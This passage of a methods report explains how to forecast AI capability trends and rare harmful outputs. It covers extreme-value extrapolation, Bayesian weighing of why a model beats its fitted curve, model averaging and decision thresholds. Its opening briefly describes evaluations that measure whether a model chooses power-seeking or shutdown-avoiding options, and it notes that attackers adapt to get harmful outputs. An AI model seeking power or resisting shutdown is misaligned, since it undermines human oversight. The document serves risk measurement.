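The method did better on multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The researchers varied the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and forecast the highest probability that the model would choose the bad option. The method's average error was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. But a model's choice between two written options may not predict what it does in real work.

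Forecasts for billions of queries are still extrapolations, because all of these deployments were simulated and none was more than 1,000 times the size of the test. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also used extreme-value forecasts, but it used 30% of its 7,725 queries for testing and 70% for deployment, so its deployment was only 2.3 times the size of its test.

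If a deployed model exceeds its forecast, the first explanation to consider is chance. In the example, even if the curve were known exactly, the worst of 100,000 queries would have an elicitation probability anywhere between 0.6% and 12% in 95% of deployments. The real range is wider because the curve is estimated from only ten test queries. A result of 5% against a forecast of 1.7% is therefore no reason to think the model has changed.

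A larger miss could occur because users ask different questions from those in the test. Jones and colleagues assumed that both sets of queries come from the same distribution, but attackers adapt to what works. The curve could also have the wrong shape, because the ten highest scores in a small test may not be extreme enough to follow the Gumbel pattern. If the developer has updated the model or its safeguards, a regime change is possible.

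Developers can separate some of these explanations by running the original test queries again on the deployed system. If the elicitation probabilities of those queries have risen, the system has changed. If they haven't, developers can draw a much larger set of queries from the original source. If the forecast holds for that set, the users' queries are the likely cause of the miss. If it fails there too, the curve was probably wrong.

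## Weighing the readings and revising the forecast

An analyst will often finish these tests with more than one plausible explanation for a deviation, and then has to decide how much weight each deserves and what that implies for the forecast. This weighing only works if the tests were run in a sensible order, because a mistake at an early step can look like almost any of the causes considered later.

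### The tests in order

1. Check the fit. Refit the curve from many starting points and use unrounded parameters. If the miss disappears, stop.
2. Compare the miss with the prediction interval, allowing for the number of models and benchmarks examined. If the result falls inside, treat the miss as noise until more results arrive.
3. Rescore the same outputs with a continuous metric.
4. Test missing factors. Rerun the finished system with other tools and budgets, then add covariates and predict model families left out of the fit.
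5. Test the form, with a lack-of-fit test if there are replicates and with held-out points if there aren't.
6. Test for a break, using a bootstrapped threshold and comparing the broken line with a smooth curve as well as a straight one.
7. Write down what each surviving reading predicts for the next model, and wait for it.

The cheap checks come first, and each protects the ones after it.

It is safer to run all the tests in steps 4 to 6 and weigh the results together than to stop at the first significant one. An analyst who stops after finding a covariate that explains the miss may never look for a break that explains it equally well. Weighing the results together also matters because each extra test adds to the risk of a false alarm.

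### A worked example

Suppose a capability index has been rising by 14 points a year, and a new model, A, scores 5 points above the curve. The fit is sound and rescoring changes nothing. The standard error for a new result is 2 points, so A is 2.5 standard errors above the curve. There are too few models for the other tests to be conclusive.

Under Bayes' rule, the probability of each reading is proportional to its prior times its likelihood. The prior is the probability the analyst gave the reading before seeing the result. The likelihood is the chance of the result, here a miss of between +4 and +6 points, if the reading is true. Noise alone would produce such a miss about 2% of the time. No formula gives the likelihoods for the other readings, so the analyst guesses 20% for each.

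Then a second model, B, also scores 5 points above the curve. Its developer used the same new training method as for model A, but more compute.

| Reading | Prior | Likelihood of A's result | Probability after A | Likelihood of B's result | Probability after B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.40 | 0.02 | 6% | 0.05 | 1% |
| Missing factor | 0.25 | 0.20 | 39% | 0.40 | 66% |
| Wrong form | 0.20 | 0.20 | 31% | 0.10 | 13% |
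| Regime change | 0.15 | 0.20 | 23% | 0.20 | 20% |

For model A, the products of prior and likelihood are 0.008, 0.050, 0.040 and 0.030. Dividing each by their sum, 0.128, gives the probabilities in the fourth column. The p-value of the miss is about 0.01, but the probability that it was noise is 6%, because noise started with the highest prior. Model A's score was equally likely under the other three readings, so it doesn't help distinguish between them, and their probabilities keep the ratio of their priors.

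Model B's result helps to separate the explanations. The missing factor gets the highest likelihood because, if the training method caused the first miss, model B should miss by about the same amount. A curve of the wrong shape gets a lower likelihood because its misses usually grow as systems get larger. A regime change gets 0.20 because the result fits a level shift well but a slope change poorly. Noise gets 0.05 instead of 0.02 because both models' scores come from the same test, so their errors are probably correlated. A correlation of 0.17 would be enough to account for that difference.

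### How much depends on judgment

The priors and most of the likelihoods in this example are judgments, so the analyst should check how the answer changes with other reasonable values.

| Change to the example | Noise | Missing factor | Wrong form | Regime change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 66% | 13% | 20% |
| Equal priors | 1% | 57% | 14% | 28% |
| Prior of 0.70 for noise, the rest in the same ratio | 4% | 64% | 13% | 19% |
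| Priors of 0.30, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.40 | 1% | 38% | 10% | 51% |
| Regime change predicts B's result as well as a missing factor does (0.40) | 1% | 55% | 11% | 33% |
| B doesn't use the new method (missing-factor likelihood of 0.05) | 3% | 19% | 31% | 47% |

Noise is improbable in every row, but the probability of a regime change ranges from 19% to 51%. The last row differs because it describes a different observation, in which a model without the new method shows the same gap. In that case, the method probably isn't the cause. An informative comparison can therefore do more to settle the question than arguing about priors.

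The 20% likelihoods are also questionable, because a vague reading can seem to explain any result. If each of the three other causes were as likely to lower a score as to raise it, the probability of a miss of +4 to +6 points would be only about 10% under each. The probability of noise after model A would then be 12%, about twice the earlier figure. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) notes that it is hard to get well-calibrated probabilities from experts in risk modelling generally.

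For specific curves, a computer can calculate the likelihood by averaging over all the parameter values the analyst considers possible. The result depends on how wide that range is, as with the Bayesian change-point model. In an example from *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (2017), making an already wide prior ten times wider hardly changes the fitted curve but divides the model's posterior probability by roughly 10.

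### Forecasting from several readings

The analyst can use these probabilities to pick the most probable reading or to combine the forecasts from all the readings. *CBMA* (2025) describes the second approach, Bayesian model averaging, which weights each model's forecast by the model's posterior probability.

Suppose the old curve predicts a score of 100 one year after model B. The analyst considers two kinds of regime change, a level shift and a doubling of the slope, and considered them equally probable before seeing model B's result. The likelihood of that result is 0.30 under the level shift and 0.10 under the doubled slope.

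| Reading | Weight | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1% | 100 |
| Missing factor, if the next model has it too | 66% | 105 |
| Wrong form, using a refitted curve | 13% | 108 |
| Level shift | 15% | 105 |
| Slope change | 5% | 119 |

The weighted average is 106, but the analyst should report the whole mixture. If each forecast has a standard error of 2 points, the 95% range is about 101 to 119, whereas picking the missing factor alone would give 101 to 109. The mixture gives a 5% chance of a score above 115. A single bell curve with the same average and spread would put that chance below 1%. (Giving every reading the same standard error is generous, since the slope after a break is usually much less certain.)

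Averages are even more misleading for time horizons, which grow exponentially. If there is a 95% chance of a 46-hour horizon and a 5% chance of a 530-hour one, the median is 46 hours but the average is 70, which matches neither reading.

Published forecasts often cover only one reading. Ho and colleagues extrapolated the trend in their capability scores and forecast a time horizon of 17 weeks in October 2028, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. They mention that AI could speed up its own development and that the trend may already have changed, but their forecast leaves out both possibilities because it extrapolates a single trend.

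Model averaging assumes that one of the candidates is true. If none is, it will eventually put all its weight on whichever is closest to the truth, even if a combination would forecast better. According to *Beyond Bayesian Model Averaging over Paths in Probabilistic Programs with Stochastic Support* (2023), the weights can also settle on one candidate too readily, and a fresh sample of data may favour a different one. Stacking instead chooses the weights that make the combined forecast best on held-out data, but it requires many held-out points, so it is of little use when only two AI models have deviated from the fitted curve.

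### When several causes act at once

The example treats the four readings as mutually exclusive, but several can apply to the same miss. One solution is to list the combinations. A missing factor, a wrong curve and a real break may each be present or absent, which gives eight cases, and the analyst can give each case a prior and a likelihood.

The analyst can also let every cause contribute part of the miss. Suppose the analyst expects the contributions of noise, a missing factor, an error in the curve's form and a regime change to be independent and centred on zero, with standard deviations of 2, 4, 1 and 2 points. Their variances are 4, 16, 1 and 4, which add up to 25. If the contributions are normally distributed, the best estimate splits model A's 5-point miss in proportion to these variances, with 0.8 points from noise, 3.2 from the missing factor, 0.2 from the curve's form and 0.8 from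 the regime change. The standard error of the missing factor's share is 2.4 points, so it may have contributed nothing. Regime changes are usually absent but sometimes large, which a normal distribution describes poorly, so it is better to give them a separate probability of being present.

Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, developed a more general version for scientific simulations, which they illustrated with data from a nuclear radiation release at Tomsk. In its simplest form, it is

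observed value = model + discrepancy + noise

The discrepancy is an unknown function of the inputs. Kennedy and O'Hagan represented it with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves, usually chosen so that nearby inputs are likely to have similar values. For a scaling law, the fitted curve takes the place of the simulation, and the analyst can add terms for known factors and a possible break.

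Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) found in a simple example that leaving out the discrepancy can make forecasts biased and overconfident. Including it corrected their predictions within the range of the data, but they recovered the true parameters only when they also had realistic prior information about the discrepancy. According to *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026), the prior for the discrepancy can influence the estimated parameters however much data researchers collect. But Tuo and Wu (2017), in *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model*, showed that the method's predictions can be reliable even when its parameter estimates are not. An analyst can therefore predict well within the range of existing models without knowing why those models deviate from the curve.

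Extrapolation is harder, because the forecast depends on how long the analyst expects the discrepancy to last. In a common version of the Gaussian process, the correlation between points a time d apart is e^(−d²/(2ℓ²)), where ℓ is a time scale the analyst chooses or estimates. A larger ℓ makes the discrepancy last longer. If the discrepancy at the latest model is 5 points, the expected discrepancy a year later is 0.7 points with ℓ = 0.5 years and 4.4 points with ℓ = 2 years.

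Forecasters may find it simpler to group the causes by what happens to the gap next. After model B, there is a 1% chance that the gap disappears, an 81% chance that it stays the same and an 18% chance that it grows. These groups don't overlap, and analysts can agree on them even if they disagree about whether a new training method counts as a missing factor or a regime change.

### Acting on an improbable break

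A decision doesn't have to follow the most probable reading. The general rule, as Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, explains it, is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost. If F is the cost of a false alarm and M is the extra cost of failing to act when action was needed, acting is better when the probability of the event exceeds

F/(F + M)

For example, suppose a developer is deciding whether to bring forward a security upgrade in case the old trend has broken. An unnecessary upgrade would waste $5 million. If the trend has broken, the total cost would be $60 million without the upgrade and $15 million with it, so failing to upgrade would cost an extra $45 million. Upgrading is therefore worthwhile if the probability of a break exceeds 5/(5 + 45), or 10%. If that probability is 20%, the expected waste from upgrading is 0.80 × $5 million = $4 million,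 and the expected extra cost of waiting is 0.20 × $45 million = $9 million. The developer should upgrade even though a missing factor is more than three times as probable as a break.

We can also be more confident in this decision than in the probabilities behind it, because the probability of a regime change is above 10% in every row of the sensitivity table. If failing to act cost only an extra $15 million, the threshold would be 25%, and the choice would depend on the priors. If failing to act cost a thousand times as much as a false alarm, the threshold would be about 0.1%. A few benchmark results could hardly push the probability that low, so the deviation would have little effect on the decision.

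*GenCast* (2023) describes a simpler threshold that weather forecasters use, C/L, where C is the cost of protection and L is the loss it prevents. People sometimes confuse the two formulas. If a false alarm costs 1 more than the right decision and a miss costs 5 more, the threshold should be 1/(1 + 5), or 1/6, but the documentation of the software library scikit-learn gives 1/5 for this example.

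### When the data can't decide

The analyst should stop testing when further tests would only reuse the same few results, and when the surviving readings predict nearly the same score for the next model. How well that score can distinguish between two readings depends on d, the difference between their forecasts in standard errors. If one of the readings is true and their errors are normal and equally large, the score will typically multiply the odds in favour of the true one by e^(d²/2). That factor is 1.6 when d is 1, which moves an even chance to only 62%, and 90 when d is 3.

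In the worked example, the forecasts for a level shift and a doubled slope diverge by 14 points a year. A model released 0.1 years after model B would typically change the odds between these two readings by a factor of 1.3, while one released 0.4 years after it would change them by a factor of about 50. Until a later release like that, the conclusion should be that the data can't separate the two readings, and it should include a forecast for each and the date by which the forecasts should differ clearly. The same applies to the dispute over Anthropic's recent acceleration.

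Cost is another reason to stop testing. In the security example, the best available choice has an expected cost of $4 million, so even a test that settled the question for certain couldn't be worth more than that for this decision.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) shows how curves that are similar over past data can give very different forecasts. It fits METR's time horizons with S-shaped growth, using one curve for base models and another for reasoning. Extended to 2029, this fit levels off in the near future, while METR's exponential trend keeps rising. The paper evaluates the fits by their errors on the data used to make them, which is weak evidence about what comes next. In November 2026, METR reported models that can finish about a week's worth of human work. This is evidence against an early plateau, but another S-shaped curve with a higher ceiling could still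 fit.

### What to fix in advance and what to report

Analysts can easily choose a curve or metric that makes a deviation look important, even without meaning to. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from research on how far social-media posts spread. Predictions of whether a post would get at least 10 reposts were close to 100% accurate, but a model that predicted the number of reposts explained only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both could publish the first result and forget the second.

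They propose that researchers register their plans in two stages, once before fitting any models and again before testing the chosen one. Machine-learning researchers tried this on a practice problem, and several might have overestimated their models' performance without it. For a scaling law, the first stage should fix the following:

- The curve: its formula, the fitting method and the rule for which models to include.
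- The interval: its level and the sources of error it counts.
- The metric: the scoring rule, including how to treat cheating, and the tools and token budget.
- The breakpoint rule: for example, at least six releases after the break, a bootstrapped p-value below 0.05 and a better BIC than a smooth curve.

In the second stage, just before the new model's results come out, the analyst records the predicted score and interval under each reading, the priors, and any factors that might matter, with the direction of their effects. Only later releases can provide a clean test, because older data were already available when the analyst registered the predictions.

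Readers also need enough detail to repeat the analysis. The full checklist from Li and colleagues asks whether training data were repeated, whether the researchers dropped any points and whether they transformed the raw scores. Fifteen of the 51 papers they surveyed didn't explain how they counted parameters or compute. There is also no consensus on how far beyond its data a scaling law remains accurate, so a report should state how far it extrapolates. Jackson and colleagues list the use of multiple models and the tracking of assumptions among the open problems in AI risk modelling, so analysts have no agreed standard to follow. A report on models A and B should contain at least these items:

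| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Old curve | The formula, unrounded parameters, fitted models and exclusions |
| Miss | +5 points for each model, with a 95% prediction interval of about ±4 around the curve |
| Search | How many models, metrics and dates the analyst examined |
| Measurement | The scoring rule, tools and budget, and any changes since the older models |
| Tests | Every factor, formula and breakpoint tried, including those that made no difference |
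| Weights | The priors and likelihoods, and the results with other values |
| Forecast | A score under each reading, and the combined range of 101 to 119 |
| Gaps | Tests that nobody could run and data that the developer withheld |

A reader who disagrees with the priors can then replace them and recalculate the forecast.
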